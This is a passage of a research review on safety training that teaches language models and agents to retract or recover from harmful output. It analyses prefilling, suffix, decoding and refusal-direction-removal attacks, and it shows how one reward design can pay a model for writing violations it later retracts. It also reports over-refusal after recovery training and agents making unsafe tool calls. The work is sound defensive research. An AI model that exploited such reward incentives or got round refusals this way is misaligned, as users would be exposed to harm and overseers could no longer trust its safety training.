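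### The critic and its rewards

In the RLBF stage, the model answers prompts freely. The critic, another language model, marks any violation and proposes the smallest edit that would remove it. The marked span shows how many tokens the model should have retracted.

The critic's prompt contains four worked examples, all mild. One changes "man" to "person" in a sentence about good leaders, and another changes "She often collaborates" to "They often collaborate" in an answer about registered nurses. A third replaces advice to throw old phones and batteries in the regular trash. The prompt tells the critic to ignore errors in mathematics and programming, but to fix answers that refuse a normal question.

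Sel and colleagues train the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer receives a reward. Training then makes the answers that scored above the average for that prompt more likely and the others less likely.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a clean answer and retracted nothing | +1 |
| Wrote a violation and left it in | −1 |
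| Retracted text that was harmless | −0.5 |
| Retracted a violation and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Retracted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |

A continuation is bad if it is unsafe, incoherent or useless. The full loss also includes the SFT loss on the injected data, so the model keeps learning to use the command even if violations become rare in its own answers.

The rewards in the table imply how sure the model should be before it retracts something. Retracting harmless text lowers the reward by 1.5, from +1 to −0.5. Leaving a violation in lowers it by 2, assuming the model would have corrected it well. The model should therefore retract when the probability of a violation is above 1.5 / (1.5 + 2), or about 43%. If it were certain to continue badly after retracting, the threshold would be about 65%. The model should be cautious under these rewards, but it shouldn't retract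 everything faintly suspicious.

### A violation can earn as much as a clean answer

A violation with a good correction earns +1, and so does an answer that never went wrong. To see what this does to the incentive, suppose that the model makes no needless retractions, retracts a violation with probability q, and then continues well with probability s. Writing a violation lowers its expected reward by

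2 − q · (0.8 + 1.2·s).

This value is 2 for a model that never retracts, so training strongly discourages violations. It falls to about 0.16 when q and s are both 0.95, and to zero when the model corrects perfectly. As the model gets better at retracting, training does less to discourage the initial violations.

The reward can even encourage violations. A model that is going to use the command anyway earns +1 if there was a violation to retract and −0.5 if there wasn't, so a model prone to false alarms would earn more by writing a violation first.

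Perhaps this doesn't matter to someone using a chat service, who sees only the corrected answer. It matters more when the violation is too long for the output handler's buffer, or when someone runs the model privately and can read everything it writes. It would also matter if the model had come to rely on the command and a provider switched it off for one category, as the design allows.

Sel and colleagues mention an additional safeguard for when the model reproduces a violation already known from the SFT data. The critic's finding can be used either to add a strong penalty to the reward or to limit the probability of that passage directly. They don't say which they used. Either method would discourage passages like the planted ones but do little about new violations.

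It would be simpler to give a corrected violation a slightly lower reward. At 0.8 instead of 1, a clean answer would always earn more than a corrected one, and the threshold for retracting would rise only from 43% to 45%.

In practice, an incentive to err doesn't always lead to errors. Kumar and colleagues gave their model a much stronger one. Ordinary reinforcement learning had taught it to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, so they added a bonus of α times the change in score between the two attempts, with α preferably above 1. A wrong answer followed by a right one then earned 1 + α in total, while two right answers earned only 2. Nevertheless, accuracy on the first attempt at MATH problems rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, the same as without the bonus. Training can reinforce deliberate mistakes only after a model happens to try them, and theirs apparently didn't. To know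 whether the same is true in safety, one would need to count the violations that RLBF models write before retracting them.

### What changed on the model's own violations

Reinforcement learning left the average failure rate on middle filling at 4.6%. On plain harmful queries, where the injected data had been weak, it reduced the rate from between 14% and 17% to between 1% and 2%, as expected from the argument about on-policy errors.

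Sel and colleagues suggest that RLBF also taught the models to write fewer violations to begin with. In a relevant test, they prevented a trained model from using the backtrack command.

| Version of the model | Attack success on plain harmful queries |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 24% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 22% |
| BSAFE+ | 14% |
| RLBF | 1% |
| RLBF, command disabled in the middle of the answer | 7% |
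| RLBF, command disabled everywhere | 18% |

The first four figures match those for Llama 3 1B in the main results, so that was presumably the model used. RLBF improved on instruction tuning by 23 points, but 17 of those disappeared when the model couldn't retract violations. At most six points came from avoiding violations, and some of those may be due to the earlier SFT. This is what one would expect if the rewards gave the model little reason to avoid violations as long as it could retract them.

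The test puts the model at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it blocks the response the model was trained to give and makes it continue from a point where it would normally have stopped. A model trained to refuse in words at that point might have done better. Still, a provider that deploys an RLBF model without a working output handler would probably lose most of the improvement.

Disabling the command only in the middle of answers raised the failure rate by six points, and disabling it everywhere raised it by another eleven. Much of the benefit on plain harmful queries therefore seems to come from retractions elsewhere, probably near the beginning, where a full RESET would have done about as well. This makes sense, since a bad answer to a harmful query is usually bad from the start. The exact split depends on how the middle is defined. The test didn't include answers to harmless questions,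 for which precise backtracking is most useful.

The ordinary reinforcement learning baseline, which penalized violations in the model's own answers, was surprisingly weak. On plain harmful queries, it lowered the average failure rate only from 26.4% to 23.8%. If a quarter of the answers to a query are unsafe, a group of eight will include both safe and unsafe answers about 90% of the time, and GRPO can learn from the difference. Real queries vary more, and some will always get safe answers or always get unsafe ones. Even so, a better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap with RLBF.

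Getting a model to use a command it has already learned may be easier than changing what it writes. The 2024 RESET models also hardly ever used their token until DPO rewarded its use.

SFT alone worked better for Sel and colleagues than it had for Zhang and colleagues, though the difference is smaller than the middle-filling results suggest. On plain harmful prompts, SFT with resets had reduced unsafe answers by 9% to 15% in relative terms, and BSAFE+ reduced them by 42%. Possible reasons for the remaining difference include that BSAFE+ had far more safety examples and started from instruction-tuned models instead of base models.

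How much of the improvement comes from injecting violations into safe text is also uncertain. Sel and colleagues describe one comparison as isolating the data construction, but it holds the data fixed and varies the model's retraction format, so it tests whether counting tokens works better than copying them. A test of the data construction would keep the format and queries the same and compare violations injected into finished answers with violations written in a single pass, as in BSAFE.

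### Suffix and decoding attacks

The models also faced the GCG suffix attack and the decoding attack that Qi and colleagues had used alongside prefilling in 2024.

| Training | GCG, AdvBench | GCG, HEx-PHI | Decoding, MaliciousInstruct | Decoding, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 65.6% | 36.5% | 84.3% | 54.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.6% | 38.3% | 81.8% | 51.7% |
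| Circuit breakers | 10.7% | 13.4% | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| BSAFE+ | 6.6% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| RLBF | 4.7% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 3.7% |

BSAFE+ beat circuit breakers in every test, though by only one point on MaliciousInstruct. RLBF improved on BSAFE+ only slightly. HEx-PHI originally had 330 requests, so the difference there is four or five answers per attack, which could easily be chance.

All four figures in the first row, for the instruction-tuned model, exactly match those that Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat before its extra training. Llama 2 isn't among the five models in the main experiments, and the table of results doesn't name a model. Four exact matches can hardly be a coincidence, so either Sel and colleagues ran these attacks on Llama 2, or they took the baseline from the earlier paper and compared it with results for newer models. In the second case, some of the apparent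 improvement would come from the change of model. The comparison between BSAFE+ and circuit breakers is more reliable, provided that both used the same model.

If the table can be taken at face value, it also complicates the argument about on-policy errors. In both attacks the model writes the harmful answer itself, as it does on plain harmful queries. Yet SFT on the injected data lowered the attacks' success rates by 84% to 99% in relative terms, compared with 42% on the LMSYS queries. The distinction between planted and self-written violations can't explain that difference. The kind of harm may matter more. The requests in the three attack sets are blatant, and a model that starts to comply with one produces text that is easy to recognise as harmful. Queries from real users are more varied, and some of the answers may be harmful in ways that the SFT model hadn't learned to notice. The tests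 may also have used different standards of harm, since Qi and colleagues counted only the worst grade on a five-point scale.

Both explanations could be true, and on-policy training may matter most for violations that are hard to see. A cleaner test would be to prefill two models with violations that one of them wrote and compare how many each model retracts.

### Usefulness and false alarms

Neither stage of training had much effect on scores on standard tests. These were MMLU, which covers general knowledge, BBH, which covers a range of difficult reasoning tasks, and the two mathematics tests from the BSAFE experiments.

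| Test | Gemma 2 9B: instruction-tuned | Gemma 2 9B: BSAFE+ | Gemma 2 9B: RLBF | Llama 3 8B: instruction-tuned | Llama 3 8B: BSAFE+ | Llama 3 8B: RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.6% | 70.1% | 70.7% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| BBH | 67.4% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 64.2% |
| GSM8K | 66.4% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 63.1% | 63.2% | 63.1% |
| MATH | 35.4% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 49.8% | 49.6% | 49.9% |

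No score moved by more than half a point. Sel and colleagues infer from this that the models backtrack mainly when there is a violation and otherwise behave like the originals. That is plausible for exam questions, which rarely come near the subjects in the critic's prompt. But the paper reports no over-refusal benchmark, and standard tests are not a reliable substitute, since they barely showed DeRTa's large increase in wrongful refusals.

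RLBF has some protection that DeRTa lacked, because it penalizes needless retractions and its critic's instructions count refusing a normal question as a fault. But the same critic determines which retractions are needless. If it flags "she" in an answer about nurses in general, it may also flag "she" in an answer about a particular nurse, and the model would then receive +1 for retracting a correct sentence. Using the same critic to count false alarms wouldn't reveal this. People would have to read a sample of the retracted passages, preferably from answers on subjects such as health, religion and politics, where harmless sentences most often look like violations.

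NeurIPS accepted the paper for its main conference track after peer review, but a limited search found no public reviews or independent replication. A replication should start by rerunning the suffix and decoding attacks on a named model, which would show where the baseline figures came from.

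## 2025 and 2026: injected violations in reasoning and in agents' actions

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A violation in the reasoning is easier to handle than one in the answer because it doesn't have to be deleted. The model can reject the bad idea in writing and reconsider, and the user needs to see only the final answer. But the model may instead use the bad idea in its answer.

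Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, showed how easily this happens. They worked mainly with small reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its large model R1. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of these, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and made other models continue from there on 313 harmful requests. The 32-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 72.2% of the time after its own reasoning, but only 35.1% when it started from the smaller model's. Conversely, starting from the larger model's first 200 words raised the smaller model's share of safe answers from 14.0% to 51.1%.

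### Rewarding a model for overruling bad reasoning

Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, uses flawed reasoning openings as training data. Another model writes each opening, which is up to 500 words long, so no flaw is inserted into safe reasoning. The model being trained continues from the opening, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers. The opening itself is masked.

The openings came from a weakly aligned 7-billion-parameter model for harmful requests, and from a copy of that model, trained on safety data until it tended to refuse, for harmless ones. For example, if a user asks how to kill a Python process, the planted reasoning might raise concerns about violence. The model being trained has to move past those concerns and answer the question. Earlier methods for planting errors in answers had planted only harmful content, and DeRTa in particular had made models refuse too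 much.

Unlike BSAFE+, RECAP needs no recovery point or prepared continuation, because the model generates its own recovery. The model must sometimes succeed, though, because DAPO, the GRPO variant used for training, discards prompts on which every attempt fails. If the model recovers in one of every 20 attempts, a group of eight attempts will include a success about a third of the time.

The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 maths problems without planted reasoning. The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

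| Test | Llama 8B: original | Llama 8B: ordinary RL | Llama 8B: RECAP | Qwen 14B: original | Qwen 14B: ordinary RL | Qwen 14B: RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same with flawed reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

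This comparison isolates the effect of the planted errors, which the BSAFE+ experiments did not. Ordinary reinforcement learning was enough for plain harmful requests. The planted reasoning helped most when the test also supplied flawed reasoning, but it also helped against jailbreaks, where the test supplied none. On the Llama model, it prevented the loss of helpfulness that ordinary reinforcement learning caused.

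The method works only if the planted openings are bad. When Peng and colleagues planted safe reasoning instead, the model became less safe than with no planted reasoning, presumably because it could earn the reward by following the opening. Planting bad reasoning in every safety prompt also worked less well than planting it in half of them, because the model never practised starting safely on its own.

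The reward depends only on the answer, so a model could earn it without correcting harmful reasoning. In one test, an attacker supplied the entire reasoning and the model had to answer at once. The Llama RECAP model still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It had no chance to reconsider, so part of what it learned must have been to distrust the reasoning it was given. Peng and colleagues report that RECAP models reconsider more often, but anyone running a service that shows users the reasoning would want to check it as well as the answers.

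### Borrowed mistakes and the model's own

Peng and colleagues found little sign that it matters which model wrote the flawed reasoning used in training. Qwen3-4B resisted 89.9% of WildJailbreak prompts when trained on flawed openings from a Llama model and 90.7% when they came from a Qwen-based one, against 80.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both sets of openings came from other models, so the comparison doesn't test whether models learn best from their own mistakes.

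Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the makers of the RESET token, did test them in *Self-ReSET*. During training, a guard model labels the model's reasoning token by token. If it marks two tokens in a row as unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores the text up to and including that token. The model later restarts from there and earns a reward if its final answer is good. The store has a limited size and drops its oldest entries first, so the stored errors stay close to those the model currently makes.

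The researchers trained three models on 3,000 prompts and ran RECAP for comparison. These are the shares of WildJailbreak prompts the models resisted:

| Training | DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-Llama 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 70.5% | 87.8% | 82.8% |
| RECAP | 74.9% | 93.0% | 80.2% |
| Self-ReSET | 91.3% | 94.6% | 95.1% |

On Qwen3-8B, RECAP did slightly worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, which conflicts with the ten-point gain that Peng and colleagues found on Qwen3-4B. The two groups used different prompts and models, and rival methods often do worse when someone else runs them. Self-ReSET also differs from RECAP in more than whose errors it uses. It cuts the reasoning just where it starts to go wrong and restarts from stored errors whenever it has any, so the model gets more practice at recovering. The results support training on the model's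 own errors but don't prove that the source of the errors makes the difference.

Self-ReSET can only store errors that the guard model detects. In a test where harmful intent entered the reasoning gradually, the two DeepSeek models trained with Self-ReSET answered safely only 23.5% and 37% of the time, compared with 2.0% and 10.5% for RECAP.

### Labelling the steps

Earlier in 2025, Zhu, Yan and colleagues trained models to judge their own reasoning as they wrote it, in *Reasoning-to-Defend*. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, reasoned through ordinary and harmful requests with instructions to keep safety in mind. The same model first tagged each step as safe, unsafe or rethink, and a guard model then tagged the steps more precisely. Smaller models learned to reproduce the reasoning and the tags.

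An extra loss sharpened the choice of tag. If t⁺ is the correct tag and t⁻ the opposite one, the loss is

L = −log σ( log p(t⁺) − log p(t⁻) ) = −log [ p(t⁺) / (p(t⁺) + p(t⁻)) ].

A model that gives the correct tag a probability of 0.6 and the opposite tag 0.2 has a loss of 0.29. With the probabilities reversed, the loss is 1.39.

The larger model wrote the unsafe steps in these data itself; nobody injected them. Because the main loss covers these steps, the smaller models learn to write unsafe steps as well as to flag them. Masking the steps would have avoided teaching the models to write them. Zhu and colleagues instead hide the unsafe reasoning from users.

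The tags helped most on the weakest models. Before training, hand-written jailbreaks succeeded against Vicuna 7B, an older chat model, 92% of the time. The rate fell to 82% after training on the reasoning alone, 49% with the tags and 37% with the extra loss as well. Llama 3 8B gained much less from the tags. Training on the reasoning alone reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, from 52% to 0%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method avoids over-refusal, but they also write that the Llama and Vicuna models may have become more prone to it.

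### Corrections without the mistake

In *UnsafeChain*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2025) start from errors made by DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, one of the three models they train. When a guard model flags one of its answers as unsafe, GPT-4.1 writes a safe version with reasoning, and the guard model checks that too. Tomar and colleagues argue that this teaches models to recover from unsafe output. However, the training examples contain only the request and the safe version, not the mistake the models are supposed to recover from. The published correction prompt doesn't include the unsafe answer either. In effect, the method uses unsafe answers to select difficult requests, then applies ordinary SFT on safe answers.

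Choosing difficult requests may still be useful. After training on the full set of 13,604 examples, the 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 77.2% of WildJailbreak prompts, up from 64.8%. Training on either of two other datasets raised the rate to about 68%. But most of UnsafeChain's examples came from WildJailbreak. On JailbreakBench, which wasn't in the training data, training on UnsafeChain and SafeChain, one of the other datasets, gave similar results, at 59.7% and 59.0%.

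Tomar and colleagues also picked 1,000 difficult cases and compared them with STAR-1, a dataset of 1,000 carefully chosen safe answers. Their selection did better in 21 of 36 comparisons and worse in 14. If the comparisons were independent and the datasets equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about one time in six.

None of these projects starts from safe reasoning and inserts a flaw, as BSAFE+ does with answers. That approach reappears in work on agents.

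### Actions can't be deleted

An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to send emails, change files or make payments. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a model in a chat can cause harm only through the user, whereas an agent can cause it directly. If an agent has emailed a customer list to the wrong person, a backtrack command could remove the email from the agent's record but not from the recipient's inbox. Deleting it from the record would make matters worse, because the agent would plan its next steps with no record of the email.

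*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) observes that an agent's final message may look harmless even though the agent has already executed an unsafe tool call. A test that grades only the final message can miss this kind of harm.

Resuming the task is harder too. In BSAFE+, the rest of the original answer fits after a retraction because the visible text has returned to its earlier state. An action changes the environment, so the original next step may no longer work. If the agent has deleted a folder, it can't open a file in it until it restores a backup. Sometimes no repair is possible. *HINTBench* (2026), a test of whether models can find the risky steps in agents' records, covers unauthorised disclosures, mistaken payments and destructive operations. A backtrack command limits the harm from a bad sentence, but a payment to the wrong account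 may do serious harm even if the agent notices the mistake immediately.

The best time to catch a bad action is therefore before the agent executes it, but agents don't reliably pause before acting. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* tested 19 open-weight models on tasks with simulated tools, and all of them typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

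### Injecting risks into harmless plans

In *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a separate guard model to check an agent's whole plan before the agent carries it out. Their data generator, AuraGen, first has a language model write a user's request and a harmless plan for it. It then picks a risk category and one of four ways to inject it. Suppose the harmless plan for arranging a meeting is to read the calendars, book a room, write an agenda, invite the team and set a reminder. The injected steps are in italics.

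| Injection | Resulting plan |
|---|---|
| Change one step | Read the calendars, book a room, write an agenda, *invite the whole company*, set a reminder |
| Replace several steps in a row | Read the calendars, *copy out private appointments, paste them into the agenda*, invite the team, set a reminder |
| Abandon the task | Read the calendars, book a room, *delete everyone's other meetings* |
| Take a detour but keep the last step | Read the calendars, *send them to an outside address, hide the message*, set a reminder |

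Of the injections, abandoning the task is the closest to the BSAFE+ recipe. The others keep some of the later steps, which may not make sense after the change, so another model scores each example on five criteria, including whether the steps still follow from one another. The best filter was a small classifier that took these scores as input. Huang and colleagues trained it on human decisions about examples for their benchmark, although they describe the benchmark as held out from all training. The benchmark therefore wasn't completely separate from training, but with only five scores as input, the classifier can't have passed on much information about it.

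They generated about 20,000 examples and used them to train Safiron, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, with SFT followed by GRPO. Safiron classifies a plan as harmless or risky and outputs the risk category and a short explanation. The reward for correctly flagging a risky plan is 1 if the category is right and 0.5 if it is wrong. The ratio of harmless to risky plans in the training data mattered more than the number of examples. Changing the ratio from 3:1 to 1:4 improved detection by 15 to 20 percentage points, while increasing the number of examples from 2,000 to 10,000 often added only 2 to 5.

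The benchmark has 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. Huang and colleagues report overall accuracy and the share of risky plans caught (which they call precision, but is usually called recall). The false-alarm rate can be calculated from these figures.

| Guard model | Risky plans caught | Harmless plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 97.3% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.0% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.3% | 49% |
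| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.2% | 31% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 99.9% | 99% |

Mixtral generated Safiron's training data, even though it was useless as a judge because it flagged almost everything. The model that makes the examples doesn't need to be good at recognising risk, because the label comes from the injection.

The general models raise so many false alarms that they may have applied a stricter idea of risk, which Safiron had learned to avoid from its training data. The benchmark's risks also come from the same four kinds of injection. The test is more varied and reliable because eight models wrote the plans and three people had to approve each one, but it doesn't measure how well Safiron catches mistakes that agents make by themselves. Risky plans would also be much rarer in ordinary use. If one plan in 1,000 were risky, a guard with Safiron's error rates would raise about 70 false alarms for each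 risky plan it caught.

Safiron flags risky plans but doesn't repair them. AuraGen has the original harmless plan for every risky one, so a developer could train a model to make the repairs by using the harmless plans as targets.

### Stopping and repairing

Several papers from 2026 do more to repair the violation or to find the exact step that went wrong. *EMBGuard* (2026) covers agents that act in physical surroundings. It starts from existing task records, marks one step that would be dangerous in the given scene, and inserts steps that remove the hazard. For instance, if the agent were about to turn on a stove with a towel beside it, the inserted step might move the towel. The rest of the original record then follows, as in BSAFE+, but *EMBGuard* inserts the repair because the danger was already there.

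*StepGuard* (2026) builds pairs of records that share their opening steps and then split into a safe and an unsafe branch, with a safety label on every action. The shared opening prevents a guard model from telling the branches apart by their subject or by how they begin. The pipeline constructs the unsafe record first, whereas AuraGen starts with the safe one. *AgentDoG* (2026) chooses a source of risk, a type of failure and a consequence, then generates a new task and record to match instead of corrupting a safe record.

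Other projects collect mistakes from real runs. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) assembled 5,288 tasks and had agents carry them out with tools, including some models chosen because they were likely to comply with unsafe instructions. The paper uses the records of these runs to train a guard model to give feedback that an agent can use to revise its plan. The records include harmless runs labelled "proceed", so that the guard also learns to recognise legitimate plans.

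*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* trains an agent on revised versions of its own failed runs. It keeps the useful parts of each run and revises the steps that caused the failure, so that the agent doesn't become safe only by giving up on the task. This teaches the agent what it should have done at those steps, but not necessarily what to do once the harm has happened, such as telling a file's owner that it has sent the file to the wrong person.

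## Tests with longer harmful openings and against other defences

Qi and colleagues trained their model on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens and tested it with openings of at most 40. Anyone who can write the start of an answer can write much more than that. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tried openings of up to 2,500 tokens. (They are not the Zhangs who made RESET and Self-ReSET.)

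Well-trained models rarely produce harmful text of that length. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a GPT model until it stopped refusing, and collected its answers to four public sets of harmful requests. The answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. In each test, a model received a request and the first part of the harmful answer, then continued it. A program searched the first 50 tokens of the continuation for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

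In models without any extra defence, 25 harmful tokens were enough to cut refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%. The same was true of gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B after 500 harmful tokens, with the range across the four sets of requests. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest questions that each method refused or flagged.

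| Defence | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless XSTest questions refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate guard model | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Re-inserted header, model writes a refusal | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Re-inserted header, internal signal | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

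Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training, meaning fine-tuning on the 2024 safety recovery examples, only moves the point of failure deeper, leaving attackers and developers in an arms race over length. The warning is fair, but the figures also allow a more favourable reading. The recovery-trained Gemma model refused about 90% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens, the longest used in training. At 500 tokens it still refused more than half the time, while the original model almost never did. What it learned therefore carried over to longer openings, though the effect weakened with length. The Llama 2 model probably did worse than Gemma, since the paper gives a general refusal rate of about 40% for recovery training at that length.

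Counting phrases is a crude way to score these answers. A model that changes to a safer subject without apologising counts as a failure, and so does one that refuses after 60 tokens. A BSAFE+ model could do badly on this test even if it worked perfectly, because it might delete the harmful passage and carry on without using any of the phrases.

Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, and between 0% and 15% of the time with the longest openings. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as deeply aligned, but they don't show that Anthropic trained it on recovery examples, so the result is weak evidence about that kind of data.

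It does show that Anthropic's interface accepted prefilled answers for that model in 2025. A provider can stop outsiders from mounting this attack on a commercial model by refusing to continue any answer that its own model didn't begin. Nobody can enforce that refusal on open-weight models, and Struppek and colleagues found in 2026 that all 50 they tested were vulnerable. Refusing prefilled answers also doesn't prevent violations that the model writes by itself.

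### Reading the model's own judgement

The two methods at the bottom of the table come from Zhang and colleagues. Both use the header, a few tokens that the chat software places between the user's message and the model's answer. Ordinary refusal training teaches the model to decide at this point whether to refuse. The researchers found that inserting the header again in the middle of an answer prompts the model to decide again, now with the harmful text in its context.

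In the simpler version, the software copies the conversation at regular intervals, for instance every 100 tokens. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the real answer and shows the refusal instead. Otherwise it throws the copy away and the answer continues. This method needs no training. It also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, whose refusal rate rose to at least 90% at every length tested. The researchers couldn't insert the header into Claude directly, so they added an extra assistant turn after the harmful text.

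The better version doesn't wait for the model to write anything. It takes the model's internal state h at one header token, a long list of numbers, and computes

P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b come from training a simple classifier on labelled examples. Researchers call such a classifier a linear probe. If the probability is high enough, the software stops the answer. The model's own weights never change.

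The probe detects harm much less reliably from the state at the most recent word of the answer than from the state at the header. Even at the header, harmful and harmless conversations look similar immediately after the request and separate as the answer gets longer. The probe therefore needs some harmful text to work, and a user may see a few words of it before the answer stops.

The near-perfect score deserves some caution because the harmful training answers and the openings in the test both came from a GPT model with its safeguards removed. The main text says that the training data came from two public collections of conversations and that all the tests lay outside them, but according to the appendix, only the harmless answers came from those collections. The training set had 30,000 answers, a third of them harmful, each sampled at 20 points, which is plenty of material for learning how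 one particular model writes.

Other results make it unlikely that the probe learned only a writing style. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the models through the prompt, so that each model wrote its own harmful answers. On Gemma 2 9B, four attacks succeeded in 76.5% of cases on average without a defence and in 2.0% with the probe, which checked every 25 tokens. On Qwen2.5 7B the rate went from 95.0% to 5.0%. (Each attack had 50 requests, so 2% is a single answer.)

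False alarms were rare. On seven standard tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge, the probe flagged between 0% and 1.8% of Gemma's answers. The 0.4% on XSTest must count only the probe's own flags, because Gemma refused 14.0% of these questions without any defence, and a probe that only stops answers can't undo those refusals. Users would still get most or all of them as well.

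The probe takes little compute because it reuses calculations the model has already made. Each check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a guard model took almost 500 milliseconds for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The comparison assumes that the guard reprocesses the whole answer at every check. Storing the guard's earlier calculations would narrow the gap but require memory.

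### Long answers and long violations

None of this tests injected violations directly. Zhang and colleagues didn't test BSAFE+, and they used harmful requests whose answers were harmful from the beginning. Stopping is the right response there because the answer has no safe part to keep. The middle-filling tests, by contrast, used answers that began well, and BSAFE+ models failed an average of only 4.6% of the time.

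The results suggest that a harder test of BSAFE+ should vary the length of the harmful text separately from where it begins. When an answer is harmful from its first token, the distance from the start of the answer is also the length of the harm, but in an injected example the two are separate. The random cut means that violations begin at many distances from the start, so a BSAFE+ model should have little trouble with one that begins at token 500. But the injection prompt asks for harm that comes quickly, and its examples run to a sentence or two. A model trained on the resulting data has little practice in recognising that the last 500 tokens were all harmful, and it may never have seen a command to remove that many.

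A model that usually detects violations early would rarely write 500 harmful tokens before stopping. A run that long is more likely when someone else supplies the text, or when the model fails to detect the first harmful sentence and continues the pattern.

The probe can detect harmful text in an answer, and checking every 25 tokens would show roughly where it occurs, but the probe cannot write a safe continuation. It was trained on openly harmful answers, so its accuracy on one mild stereotype in an otherwise good answer about leadership is unknown. A service could use the probe to detect violations and a BSAFE+ model to repair them, but neither group of researchers tested this combination.

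### Recovery training on five models

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) compares several defences, including recovery training, on five models. The six attacks used in the comparison manipulate the prompt but not the start of the answer. The table shows the average attack success rate, the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered, and the MT-Bench score for helpfulness in conversation. Each cell gives the figure before and after recovery training.

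| Model | Attack success | Harmless XSTest questions answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 2.2% | 72% → 30% | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% | 7.0 → 4.8 |

Three of the models became very safe but also refused most harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Qi and colleagues reported only a small loss of helpfulness, but they didn't report results on such questions. The models still answered about 96% of ordinary harmless requests, the kind that the recovery recipe includes. DeRTa showed the same pattern in 2024. Both results probably come from a lack of harmless but alarming requests in the training data. The test had only 50 questions, but drops this large in the share answered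 can't be chance.

Gemma 2 9B hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues found something similar, with an average attack success rate of 76.5% before recovery training and 62.5% after. AutoDAN succeeded slightly more often against the trained model than against the original. The two groups may have used the same publicly released model, in which case their findings aren't independent. On Llama 2 7B, recovery training reduced the average attack success rate from 47.0% to 12.0%.

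Coalson and Hong looked inside the models for an explanation. Earlier research had found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in a model's internal states, which one can estimate as

r = (average state on harmful requests) − (average state on harmless requests).

To remove this direction from a state h, one subtracts the part of h that points along it:

h′ = h − [(h · r) / (r · r)] · r.

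With this direction removed, plain harmful requests succeeded against Llama 3 8B 92.0% of the time before recovery training and 2.0% after it, so the trained model had acquired other ways to refuse. For Gemma 2 9B, the success rate fell only from 60.0% to 42.5%, and recovery training had evidently left this model dependent on a single mechanism. An attack that scrambles the word order of a request reduced activity along the trained Gemma model's refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded 82.0% of the time. When the researchers artificially restored the direction, the attack never succeeded, while adding a random direction of the same strength left its success rate at 80.0%.

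Coalson and Hong try to make refusal fail-closed, meaning that the model stays safe when one part fails. They find a refusal direction, remove it, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this for up to ten rounds, finding a new direction each time and keeping the earlier ones removed. The resulting models had an average attack success rate of 1.6%, compared with 11.1% for recovery training, and answered more of the harmless questions on average. The comparison on harmless questions somewhat favours the new method, because its training data included 200 other questions from XSTest.

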